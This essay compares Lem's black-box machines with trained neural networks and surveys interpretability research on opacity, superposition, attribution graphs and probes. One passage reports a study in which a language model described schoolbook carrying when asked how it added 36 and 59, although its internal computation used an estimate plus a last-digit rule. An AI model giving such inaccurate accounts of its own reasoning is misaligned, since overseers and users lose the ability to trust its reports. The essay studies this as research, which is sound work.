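An economic coordinator could produce proofs too. Suppose it describes a country in 10,000 equations and proves that, according to them, a certain tax plan leads to the lowest unemployment. Lean could check this proof, and the government could be sure that the conclusion followed from the equations. But if one equation misdescribes how shopkeepers respond to a tax, the plan may fail even though the proof is valid. Economists disagree mostly about assumptions like this one, which Lean doesn't check.

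The government could try the plan in one region first. This would test the equations against real shopkeepers, but it might take years, and if the plan works there, it may be because it draws jobs away from other regions.

The goal is also harder to state than a theorem. Two mathematicians who disagree about a formal proof can look for the first step that only one of them accepts. Two of Lem's coordinators may recommend different plans because one gives more weight to jobs and the other to stable prices, and that disagreement can't be traced to a faulty step.

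However, if the controller can see that the machines differ only in these weights, he does not need his coin. He can choose between them himself, since this is a question of values, as in Kołakowski's objection. He would need the coin if the machines assigned the same weights but made different forecasts for the same plan.

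## Trained neural networks compared with Lem's black box

Nobody has built Lem's economic coordinator, but engineers now routinely make neural networks in roughly the way he proposed. They decide what results they want, and an automatic procedure called training finds a network that produces them. A neural network is a program made of many simple numerical units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and passes a result on to other units. Training adjusts the weights until the network's final outputs are close to the right ones.

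### One training step

Suppose a hospital wants to predict how many days a patient will stay. The network receives two numbers, the patient's previous admissions (x₁) and planned operations (x₂). It has one unit in the middle and three weights, a, b and c:

h = max(0, ax₁ + bx₂)

prediction = ch

The middle unit outputs its total if the total is positive, and 0 otherwise. Without a nonlinear step like this, a network of any size would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

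The weights start at arbitrary values, say a = 0.5, b = 0.25 and c = 2. The first patient has one previous admission and two planned operations, so h is 1. The network predicts a stay of two days, but the patient stays for three. The engineers measure the error by squaring the difference, which gives 1.

The computer now works out how the error would respond to a small change in each weight. Raising c by 0.01 raises the prediction by 0.01. Raising a by 0.01 raises it by 0.02, because c doubles the effect, and raising b by 0.01 raises it by 0.04, because there are two operations. At this point the squared error falls twice as fast as the prediction rises, so the slopes are −2 for c, −4 for a and −8 for b. Gradient descent moves every weight a little way in the direction that reduces the error. Here the computer multiplies each slope by 0.01 and subtracts the result from the weight:

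| Weight | Old value | Slope of the error | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | −4 | 0.54 |
| b | 0.25 | −8 | 0.33 |
| c | 2 | −2 | 2.02 |

With the new weights, the network predicts 2.42 days, and the error falls from 1 to about 0.33. The steps have to be small because the slopes are accurate only near the old weights. With a step ten times as long, the network would have predicted 6.6 days, and the error would have been about 13.

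Training repeats this step many times, usually with several examples at once. One backward pass through the units gives the slopes for all the weights, even if there are billions. The slopes show which way to change each weight, as if each of Ashby's thousand wheels had an arrow showing which way to turn it. The homeostat, by contrast, had to try its settings blindly.

A language model learns in the same way, but its task is to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The usual error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The error is 1.39 if that probability was 0.25, and 0.69 if it was 0.5. Nobody has to supply the correct answers, because the text already contains them.

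### What the engineers choose

Engineers choose how many units the network has, how they connect and what each does with the sum of its inputs. They also choose the data, the measure of error and the size of the training steps. These choices strongly affect how well the network works. For example, a hospital that trains its network only on surgical patients should not expect it to do well with pneumonia patients.

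The engineers do not choose the final weights, and the results they ask for don't fully determine those weights. The weights 3, 0 and 1 would have given the right answer for the first patient, and so would 0, 1.5 and 1. The first set ignores operations, and the second ignores previous admissions. Data from more patients would help to decide between them, but training doesn't guarantee what the network will predict for a kind of patient missing from the data.

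Other differences between weights do not affect the output. Doubling a and b and halving c gives the same prediction for every patient. In a larger network, ten units in one layer can be arranged, with their weights, in 3,628,800 orders without changing any output. Ashby would have called these networks isomorphic.

An engineer can therefore understand training completely and still not know what procedure it has produced. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, could certainly have explained the table above, but *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* (If Anyone Builds It) quotes him as saying in 2024 that it was "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work".

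### Where Lem's description fits

| Lem on the black box | A trained network |
|---|---|
| The builder has no theory of it beforehand (p. 94) | True of the task, but not of the training |
| Only the right outputs matter (p. 97) | True while training lasts |
| The designer does not know the function linking inputs to outputs (p. 97) | He has the whole function, in a form he cannot use |
| Nobody knows its inner states (p. 103) | Engineers can record all of them |
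| It has no algorithm (pp. 97–98) | It is an algorithm in the ordinary sense |

The first two rows are central to Lem's proposal, and trained networks fit them well. A team can train a network to translate without a theory of grammar, just as his engineer jumps the ditch without a theory of jumping. Training is also selection in Ashby's broad sense, because it picks one set of weights from all possible sets according to results. But it is much better guided than anything Lem describes, by mathematics that engineers understand.

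The other rows fit badly because a network is a file, which makes it far easier to study than the brain, the pond or the economy. An engineer can copy it, run it again on the same input, or change one weight and see what happens. Nobody can do this with a tank of ciliates. A network whose weights no longer change also stays the same however many experiments are run on it, unlike an animal that learns.

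Lem's own examples of algorithms include a computer program that translates from one language into another, which many networks now do. (Later in the chapter he says that purely algorithmic methods cannot translate successfully between natural languages, because words do not correspond one to one. He was probably thinking of fixed rules for replacing words.)

The third row is the most interesting. In the hospital example, the designer knows the function after one step of training and can put it into words: each previous admission adds about 1.1 days to the predicted stay, and each operation about 0.7. For a network with seven billion weights, which is small by current standards, he has an equally exact formula, but reading out the weights at one a second would take him more than 220 years. The network does roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight to produce a single token. Doing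 these by hand, at one calculation a second, would take him about 440 years.

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a similar problem. A computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce "a mountain of computer tape", and nobody could find the turbulence in it. The owner of a neural network also has a complete record of its calculations but lacks a description short enough for a person to use. How short it must be depends on what the owner wants to know; the doctors in the pneumonia project, for example, needed only one sentence about asthma.

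### Same question, different answer

A language model often gives different answers to the same question, much as Lem says a society may behave differently when a situation recurs. Most of this variation is deliberate. For a given text, the network calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a separate routine then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Engineers can repeat the random picks exactly by reusing the seed, the number the computer uses to generate its random-looking choices. They can also skip the random pick and always take the most probable token, a method called greedy decoding.

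Even greedy decoding does not guarantee the same answer twice, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the result. In one common 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Suppose a computer adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in this format. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is large enough that adding 1 rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, it rounds the result back to 1, then does the same after adding 0.0027, so the total is 1.

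Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. They ran four models with greedy decoding on twelve setups that combined two types of graphics processor, two processor counts and three batch sizes (the number of questions processed together). The weights and questions stayed the same. With the 16-bit format, one seven-billion-weight model's accuracy on competition mathematics had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across the setups, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. With 32-bit numbers, both variations disappeared on that test, and only small ones remained on others.

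Such tiny errors matter because the two leading tokens are sometimes almost equally probable. In one case the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. On another arrangement "have" led by 46.65 per cent to 46.64 per cent. Once the two answers differ by a word, the model continues from different texts, and the answers can become very different.

Users see this variation even when the equipment stays the same. Willison (2025) quotes work from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that attributes it mostly to the changing load on the server, rather than to processors finishing their share of the work in an unpredictable order, which was a common explanation. A server handles several people's requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers, so a user's answer may change because more people are using the service. *The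 Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch and still depend on which batch a request lands in.

Batch size is what Lem called a "hidden parameter", like Mr Smith's forgotten briefcase. Engineers can remove its effect. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a working system whose routines add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that such measures have a drawback, which is presumably why most services did not use them.

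Lem's test on page 98 does not exclude trained networks. With the same weights, input, seed and order of arithmetic, a network produces the same output, although an AI agent that searches the web may get different search results the next day. Even so, the only sure way in general to find out what a model will write is to run it, and a small change to the question may lead to a different answer.

### More concepts than units

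One unit in a trained network often responds to several unrelated things, which makes the weights hard to interpret. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to city names, date formats and words from programming languages. If each unit stood for one concept, reading the weights would be slow but informative. A large weight between a unit for "asthma" and one for "low risk" would have alerted the pneumonia researchers.

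The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has units. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates it with colours. One unit represents red, another represents blue, and both active together represent purple, so two units store three colours. But nobody can tell from these units alone whether the network has received something purple, or something red next to something blue.

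A single unit can store two concepts. For example, it could take the value 1 when a text is in French, −1 when a text mentions a dog, and 0 when neither is true. A later unit can detect French texts by ignoring negative values, and another can detect mentions of dogs by reversing the sign and then ignoring negative values. This fails when a French text mentions a dog, because the two values cancel. But if one text in 100 is French and, independently, one in 100 mentions a dog, both are true of only one text in 10,000. When concepts are rare, storing twice as many may be worth an occasional mistake.

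How much information someone can recover about the two concepts depends on how they read the unit. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a method that can ignore negative values loses a share of the information that approaches zero as the concepts become rarer. A method that can only multiply the unit's value by one constant and add another leaves at least half the variation in each concept unexplained, however rare the concepts are.

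Superposition makes single weights hard to interpret. If two connected units each represent four concepts, the weight between them affects sixteen pairs of concepts. An engineer who sees that the weight is 0.37 can't tell which pair accounts for that value, or whether any single pair does.

The evidence for superposition is strongest in small networks built to study it. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) takes these toy models as proof that superposition happens in at least some situations. In large language models it remains a hypothesis, though a widely used one. Units can also have mixed meanings for other reasons. If one unit stores the sum of two concepts and another stores their difference, both units respond to both concepts, even though each concept could have had its own unit. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by whether the concepts overlap in the network as a whole,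 not by how single units behave.

Superposition is not inevitable either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) attributes it to designs that allow it, since gradient descent will pack concepts together if nothing stops it. In the hospital example, the error depends only on the predicted number of days, so making each unit represent a single concept does not in itself reduce the error. Some researchers are trying to design networks whose concepts are easier to separate. A network is therefore opaque to its makers partly because they trained it only to give good answers, which is close to Lem's point that engineers would not need to understand such a system.

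### What philosophers mean by opacity

Philosophers most often quote the definition of epistemic opacity that Humphreys gave when writing about computer simulations. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all its "epistemically relevant elements", which are roughly the parts that bear on whether to believe the result. It is essentially opaque to the person if their nature makes it impossible ever to know them all. Lem conflates two claims that these definitions separate, that nobody knows how a box works and that nobody can know.

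Lem's other claim, that nobody needs to know, depends on what counts as "relevant". If every weight is relevant, a network with seven billion weights is essentially opaque to every human. If the only relevant element is whether asthma lowers the predicted risk, it is opaque only until someone tests it for that. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, stresses that people with different interests will count different elements as relevant, and that they often have no common standard.

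A simulation and a network are also opaque in different ways. A meteorologist cannot follow every step of a simulated storm, but she knows which variables stand for air pressure and temperature because people wrote the equations. Greif reports the philosopher Florian Boge's distinction between not knowing how a model operates and not knowing what it represents. The meteorologist mainly has the first problem, while an engineer looking at a trained network usually has both.

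The philosopher Anders Søgaard (2024) makes a different distinction. He calls a network inference-opaque if experts inspecting it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. He calls it training-opaque if they cannot say how its weights resulted from its training data. The hospital network's outputs are easy to explain, but it shows how training opacity begins. Suppose another patient, with the same two numbers as the first, goes home after two days. If the network learns from the three-day patient and then from the two-day patient, it ends up predicting 2.24 days. In the opposite order, it ends up predicting 2.42 days. Someone who had the final weights and both records would still need to know the order to explain the weights.

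Søgaard looks for the causes of opacity by taking a model that people can understand, such as a short list of if-then rules, and adding one suspect property at a time. He tests five: size, continuous values, nonlinearity, units without a set meaning, and training in small batches whose order matters. He concludes that size is enough to make a model inference-opaque, and that order-dependent training is usually enough to make it training-opaque. The other three are not enough for either. The kink in the hospital network, for instance, is nonlinear but easy to follow, because it works like an income tax that starts above a threshold.

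Søgaard's conclusion about size is slightly too strong. A table of the squares of the first billion numbers is enormous, yet anyone can understand it, because "multiply the number by itself" describes every entry. A large network is hard to understand because nobody has found such a simple description of it. He comes close to saying this when he compares explaining a network to summarising a novel. A shorter summary is easier to take in but leaves out more, so a one-page version of *The Lord of the Rings* will not explain everything that happens in it.

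His definition also depends on what counts as inspection. Nobody can learn much from a printout of the weights, but experts have better methods. Raleigh and Knoks (2025), in *Clarifying the Opacity of Neural Networks*, cite Søgaard and Boge alongside experiments in which researchers worked out how small networks add numbers. Someone who can run such experiments may find a network less opaque than someone who only reads its weights.

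### Whether Lem foresaw deep learning

Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers. Brown (April 2026) claims in *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop* that Lem "anticipated the deep learning revolution". Brown combines passages from different parts of the book to support this claim. On page 94, Lem proposes treating the intelligence amplifier as a black box, and on page 98 he says that people can construct such systems without prior designs. On pages 141 and 142, he prefers devices that work approximately to devices that work by strict logic. He then turns to perceptrons, early neural networks that could learn to recognise simple images. Brown finds Lem's prescience astounding.

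Lem was describing machines that already existed. The American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had introduced the perceptron in the late 1950s, but Mortimer Taube's *The Myth of Thinking Machines* (1961) listed it among devices that people wrote about as though they were real. Lem replies to Taube that perceptrons do exist, and describes them (p. 142) as an artificial retina joined to "pseudo-neuron" elements with random connections, which learn to recognise letters or digits under the control of a fairly simple algorithm.

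The perceptrons of Lem's day could not recognise faces or read texts, but he thought they were an important step towards machines that could read. He expected such machines to save the time that operators spent translating every task into a form a computer could accept. He found more complex perceptrons "very promising" and thought they might help people to understand intuition. His judgement was good, though cautious. He may have written this passage after 1964, because in the same pages he describes experiments on chess players' eye movements that the Soviet psychologist Oleg Tikhomirov seems to have published only around 1966.

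The best evidence for Brown's argument is Lem's remark about perceptrons, which Brown does not quote. Lem says that perceptrons "more or less" work, although there is no general formal theory of how to tell images apart. This is very nearly the black-box principle, applied to the ancestor of today's networks, but Lem does not make the connection. The passage comes more than forty pages after "The Black Box" and does not use the term. Perceptrons would have been an awkward example for him, since they learn by an algorithm and, as he points out, a digital computer can imitate them.

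Lem also looked for black boxes mainly in living cells and chemistry, whereas neural networks succeeded on ordinary digital electronics. His list on page 99 includes the molecular engineering of solids, which might cover a microchip, but he presents the ciliates and chemical solutions as a departure from ordinary electronic parts.

Brown also says that Lem was convinced that machine intelligence would be "evolved, rather than designed". But Lem had ruled out a second, technical evolution as far too slow. Brown supports the claim with Lem's remark that the language of chromosomes creates philosophers while ours creates only philosophies, but replaces "ours" with "[design]". Lem's later fiction supports the claim better. In *Golem XIV* (1973), a superintelligent computer comes from a method called the "invisible evolution of reason".

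In *Existential Technologies*, Konior reads *Summa Technologiae* as a book about the broad tendencies of technology rather than particular future tools. By that standard Lem did very well. He saw that engineers might build a working machine before anyone had a theory of how it worked, and that they would accept it for its results. He did not foresee that they would do this with perceptrons, although he had read about them and thought they had a future.

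## Whether makers can find out how a trained network works

Engineers can record everything that happens inside a neural network, so they can test Lem's claim that nobody can know how a black box works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use these records to work out what procedure a network follows.

By November 2026, makers had worked out the whole procedure used by some very small networks, but not by any large language model. In large models, they could sometimes identify the concepts behind an answer and change the answer by changing those concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey published that month, concludes that many behaviours remain unexplained. It adds that the most detailed methods can need more computing power than is practical for the leading models.

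### Addition on a dial

The standard example of a fully understood trained network is one that adds modulo 113. It receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and must give their sum, minus 113 if the sum is 113 or more, so 100 plus 50 gives 37. Hours on a clock add in the same way, which is why five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It learned to answer the others almost perfectly. The network received the numbers as 113 unrelated symbols, so it had no initial information that 5 comes after 4.

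The network had learned to add numbers by a kind of rotation, like a hand moving around a dial with 113 marks, 14 marks for every unit. The number 100 moves the hand 1,400 marks, or twelve full turns and 44 marks. The number 50 moves it six full turns and 22 marks. Together they leave the hand at mark 66, where 37 would also leave it.

The network does this with sines and cosines, which give the hand's position as two coordinates. If w is the angle the hand moves for each unit, the procedure for adding a and b is as follows:

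1. Look up cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. Combine the two turns: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every possible answer c, turn the hand back by c and calculate cos(w(a + b − c)). This is 1 if the hand returns to its starting point, and less if it does not.
4. Do the same on four more dials, where each unit moves the hand 35, 41, 42 or 52 marks. Add up the scores and choose the c with the highest total.

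One dial would leave very little margin for error. On the first dial, 29 and 45 are each one mark away from 37, so they score 0.998, while 37, the right answer, scores 1. On the other dials they are farther from 37. If all five dials count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6.

Tom Lieberum, a member of the team, found early on that activity inside the network rose and fell in regular waves. Nanda then worked out the procedure from the weights, largely by hand. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. The team also tested the explanation by interfering with the network. When they replaced the real scores with this sum, the error fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. When they removed the parts of the activity that carried the five dials, the error rose to 5.27, worse than the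 4.73 that guessing would give.

Nobody could have discovered the dials from the inputs and outputs alone, because a network that had memorised all 12,769 answers would produce exactly the same table. This network soon memorised the training pairs but got most of the others wrong until it had gone through the training data about 10,000 times. The researchers measured how much it relied on the five dials and saw the new procedure growing from about the 1,400th pass, but its answers showed almost no sign of it for the next 8,000 passes.

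Later work confirmed the dials but showed that they are not the only solution. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the explanation to other operations with a similar structure. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that changing the training settings had led to quite different procedures, and that one simpler type of network used 56 dials for a problem of this size. It proposes a more abstract procedure to cover them all. In 2026, researchers were still studying how the dials emerge from random starting weights, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* offered an answer that year.

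It also helped that the sine and cosine formulas were centuries old, so Nanda could recognise them. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that exact analysis is harder for other kinds of modular arithmetic, because not all of them have such a formula. Tasks such as writing a polite letter have no known formula either.

### Separating the concepts

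In a large language model, researchers cannot even begin with single units, because most units respond to several unrelated things, probably as a result of superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. It takes the activity of one layer of the model, describes it with a much longer list of numbers, and then has to rebuild the activity from the list. In a common version, training reduces this quantity:

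(difference between real and rebuilt activity)² + λ × (sum of the numbers in the list)

The first part rewards accuracy. The second penalizes using many numbers at once, so most stay at zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Researchers hope that each number will stand for a single concept, which they call a feature. They name each feature by reading the texts in which its number is large.

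A short list of features can be wrong. Suppose one unit stands for red and another for blue, and both have the value 1. The autoencoder can list red and blue, for a penalty of 2, or use a single purple feature that points halfway between them, for a penalty of only 1.41 by Pythagoras's theorem. The penalty therefore favours purple, which is correct if the text describes a purple car but wrong if it describes a red car parked next to a blue one.

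### Tracing one answer

An attribution graph is a diagram of how one feature leads to another as a model produces a particular answer, which a list of features does not show. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the method at Anthropic, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, March 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model.

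They first built a replacement model, in which 30 million features do roughly the work of the original's units. The original also moves information from one word to another, and they copied the result for each prompt without trying to explain how this happens. Wherever the replacement still differed from the original, they added a correction that nobody can interpret. They then calculated how strongly each active feature affected the others, deleted the weak links and grouped related features by hand.

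One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answered "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce Austin, so the model did not rely only on an answer memorised from a similar sentence. The graph also showed a direct link from Dallas to Austin, which means the model used a shortcut alongside these two steps.

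The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on the original. They suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features they had found with a similar question about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than the graph alone, because a model that had only memorised "Dallas, Austin" would not use the state to find the answer.

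Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published a selection of the successes, and even these cover only a small fraction of what happened inside the model. When the method works, an experienced researcher needs an hour or two to get the overall picture of one graph. If failed attempts take as long, a researcher can produce about one good explanation per working day, and each explanation covers one answer to one prompt.

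### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how the model adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated that the sum was near 92. Another worked only on the last digits, using a memorised rule that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95, the right answer.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is how schools teach addition, but the graph contained no such steps. They also traced the answer inside this longer conversation and found the same estimate and last-digit rule as before.

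Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model having learned the two skills separately. It learned to add because training rewarded correct sums, but it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written, so neither process made the explanation match the calculation.

Lem's jumper cannot describe what his brain did either, but he gives no explanation. The model gives a fluent, plausible explanation that is wrong, and a listener may well believe it because the method described does lead to 95. In this respect, the model is easier to misunderstand than Lem's black box, which offers no explanation of itself.

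The result does not mean that everything a model writes about its reasoning is false, because here the model gave its answer in one word and explained it afterwards. A model that writes out its steps first can use them to reach the answer, as a person does with pencil and paper.

The same features were also active in text that did not ask for a sum. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model had to predict the year. The journal's first volume is from 1960, so the year is 1959 plus 36, and the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for numbers ending in 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. A tester who saw only the model's answers would have had little reason to check whether it used addition to date a reference.

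### What a model can put into words

In July 2026 Anthropic's researchers published a way to separate what a model can report from what it does automatically. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each word in the vocabulary, the lens estimates how a slight change in the model's internal state would affect the chance of that word appearing, now or later in the text, averaged over a thousand sample texts. Researchers can then use the model's state at any moment to list the words the model is most disposed to produce.

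Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a question about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared on the list, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

In another experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then identified the language as French. When asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model had information about the language in more than one form, and it used a different form for writing than for answering questions.

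The patterns that the lens detects never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed the most active ones throughout a text, the model still wrote fluently and picked facts out of passages about as well as before, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

This is the strongest parallel with the jumper, because it shows how little of the model's activity is in a form that the model can put into words. It also shows a limit of the lens, which is best at reading what the model could have reported anyway and misses most of the processing involved in writing good Spanish. The lens also looks only for concepts that are single tokens in the vocabulary, and its results from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable. The researchers call it approximate and incomplete.

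Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an openly available model, so the method does not depend on access to Anthropic's own.

### Setbacks

It is hard to tell how well a sparse autoencoder works, because nobody has a list of the concepts that a real model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by creating artificial data from features they had chosen. The autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of those features. Real models may be easier or harder to analyse than this data, but the result shows that an autoencoder can produce a set of features without finding most of the true ones.

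Google DeepMind had already become doubtful about autoencoders by March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who had worked extensively on autoencoders, tested whether these helped with a practical task, detecting harmful requests from users. The team compared them with a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the model's internal state by a weight and adds up the results. Engineers set these weights using examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless.

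To make the test difficult, the researchers included disguises that had not appeared in the training examples and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The linear probe was almost perfect even on these. A detector based on a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. One that used about twenty features could, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new disguises. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

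A probe may beat an autoencoder at this task without explaining anything about the model. The researcher Sam Marks objected that even a perfect separation of the model's concepts might not produce a better detector, so the test is weak evidence about whether autoencoders find the right concepts. His objection to the main comparison is fair, but another of the team's results is harder to dismiss. A linear probe did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity than on the original, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost information about harmful intent, and that an explanation based on its features would lack that information too.

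The autoencoders did help the team notice that requests from one source more often ended in brackets, an accidental clue in the data. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could detect such clues about as well. Smith and colleagues made autoencoders a lower priority without giving them up. They also doubted whether a model has one true set of concepts to find.

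Their list of known faults cites a longer one in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). The contributors to that paper worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and several other institutions, so concern about the methods extended beyond one disappointed team.

Neel Nanda, who had recovered the whole procedure of the addition network, led the DeepMind team. In September 2025 he told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead, because he saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. That December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explained that his team had stopped aiming for complete understanding and now chose tasks on which it could measure progress. His change of mind does not prove that complete understanding is impossible, but few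 people were better placed to judge how far the early success could be extended.

Many newer language models are harder to study because they contain groups of units called experts, only a few of which process any given token. A researcher who changes something in one layer may also change which experts are used in later layers, and then cannot easily tell which of the two changes affected the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* mentions models with 256 experts in a layer.

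AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, are even harder to understand. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) says that the mechanisms behind their failures in realistic settings remain largely unknown. An attribution graph covers a single step, but an early mistake may have no visible effect until much later in the task.

### What would count as understanding

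Whether makers can know how a network works depends partly on what they need to know. Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording noted in 2019 that a program that learns to recognise objects can take fewer than a hundred lines of code, while the network it produces has millions of weights. They suggested that neuroscientists might also find it easier to understand how a brain learns than what it has learned. If understanding the training is enough, engineers already understand their networks. But the doctors in the pneumonia project needed to know what the network had learned about asthma, which they would not have found in the training program.

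A stricter test is whether someone can use the explanation in place of the network. Nanda's five cosines pass because they can replace the network's scores without making its answers worse. The 30 million features of Lindsey and colleagues fail because they need a new correction for every prompt. The researchers can still predict the effects of particular changes, such as replacing Texas with California, so they do understand part of the model.

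An explanation can also fit a network's behaviour without being correct. Ashby's observer could not tell a box of relays from a box with a clerk inside, and a replacement model may give the original's answers by a different procedure. Unlike the observer, researchers can test both models by changing what happens inside them. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that several descriptions may fit all the results of such tests, and that the choice between them can depend on what the researcher finds interesting.

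Suppose researchers eventually produce a complete and correct explanation with 30 million features. Reading their names at ten seconds each would take nine and a half years without a break. If each feature affects a hundred others, there are also three billion connections, which would take another 95 years to read at one a second. Lindsey and colleagues expect something like this, since they think only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe the model faithfully.

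No individual could know all of such an explanation, so in one sense Lem would be right. But he also says that society can understand what no individual does, because its members' partial knowledge adds up. If 3,000 specialists each learned 10,000 features, society would understand the network in this sense, and anyone with a question about asthma could ask the right specialist.

The work can be divided this way only if each specialist can understand their part separately. In the addition network they mostly could, because 433 of the 512 units in its middle layer worked largely with one dial each. Claude 3.5 Haiku is harder to divide this way. One of its features responds to texts about law and government in Texas, but it also helped produce the answer "Austin" when the law was irrelevant. A specialist in that feature would have to know what the rest of the model was doing at the time.

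The specialists would also have to finish while people were still using the model. Claude 3.5 Haiku was five months old when Lindsey and colleagues published their selected cases. By July 2026, Anthropic's researchers were applying the Jacobian lens to that model's successors.

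## Whether makers need to know how their systems work

Researchers can explain some of what a large language model does, but explaining a single answer may take them hours. That work is worth doing only if somebody needs the explanation. Lem expected that the designer of a black box would not need one as long as the box gave the right results.

People already depend on many things they cannot explain. Lem's best example is the brain. In Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016), the machine-learning researcher Pierre Baldi also uses it, telling scientists that they trust their brains all the time without knowing how they work. Doctors relieved patients' pain with aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it works.

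Vane's discovery also explained why aspirin can damage the stomach, and chemists used this knowledge of the mechanism to design gentler painkillers, including Vioxx. But it took a trial to show that Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, and the drug came off the market in 2004.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, posed this as a dilemma, which *All Boxes Are Black* (2020) quotes. A cancer patient chooses between a machine surgeon that cures 90 per cent of patients but cannot explain how it works and a human surgeon who cures 80 per cent. Hinton asks whether the machine should be illegal. The data specialist Vicki Boykis replied with a choice between two machines that each cure 80 per cent, one running on outdated software and the other on spreadsheet lookups. Her joke has a serious side, since a cure rate describes a system as it was when someone measured it.

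Holm (2019), a materials scientist, begins *In defense of the black box* with Deep Thought, the computer in Douglas Adams's novels that gives 42 as the answer to life, the universe and everything. She asks what use an answer is without the reason for it. She argues that such an answer is useful when a mistake would do little harm compared with the benefit of being right, or when no other method works as well. Scientists can also use an unexplained answer to decide what to investigate next.

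Aspirin is in one respect an easier case than a neural network, because every tablet contains the same molecule and a trial in one year is good evidence about tablets sold in the next. But a company may replace its language model every few months, and the new version has no track record of its own.

### Reliability without insight

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, argue that people can be justified in trusting computer simulations that nobody can follow step by step. They accept Humphreys's point that such simulations are opaque, but hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true results.

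An example borrowed from the philosopher Alvin Goldman compares two espresso machines that each make a good cup today, one because it is reliable and the other by luck. The cups may taste the same, but only the reliable machine is likely to make another good one tomorrow, whether or not its owner understands how the pump works.

Someone still has to establish that the machine is reliable. In Goldman's theory, a belief can be justified even if the believer has never checked the process that produced it. Durán and Formanek think science needs more. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated may need random starting positions, and nobody should trust its results if the program that generates those positions follows a hidden pattern. The researcher needs a reason to trust that program, and then a reason to trust the test she used on it. Durán and Formanek admit they cannot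 say where this chain of reasons ends.

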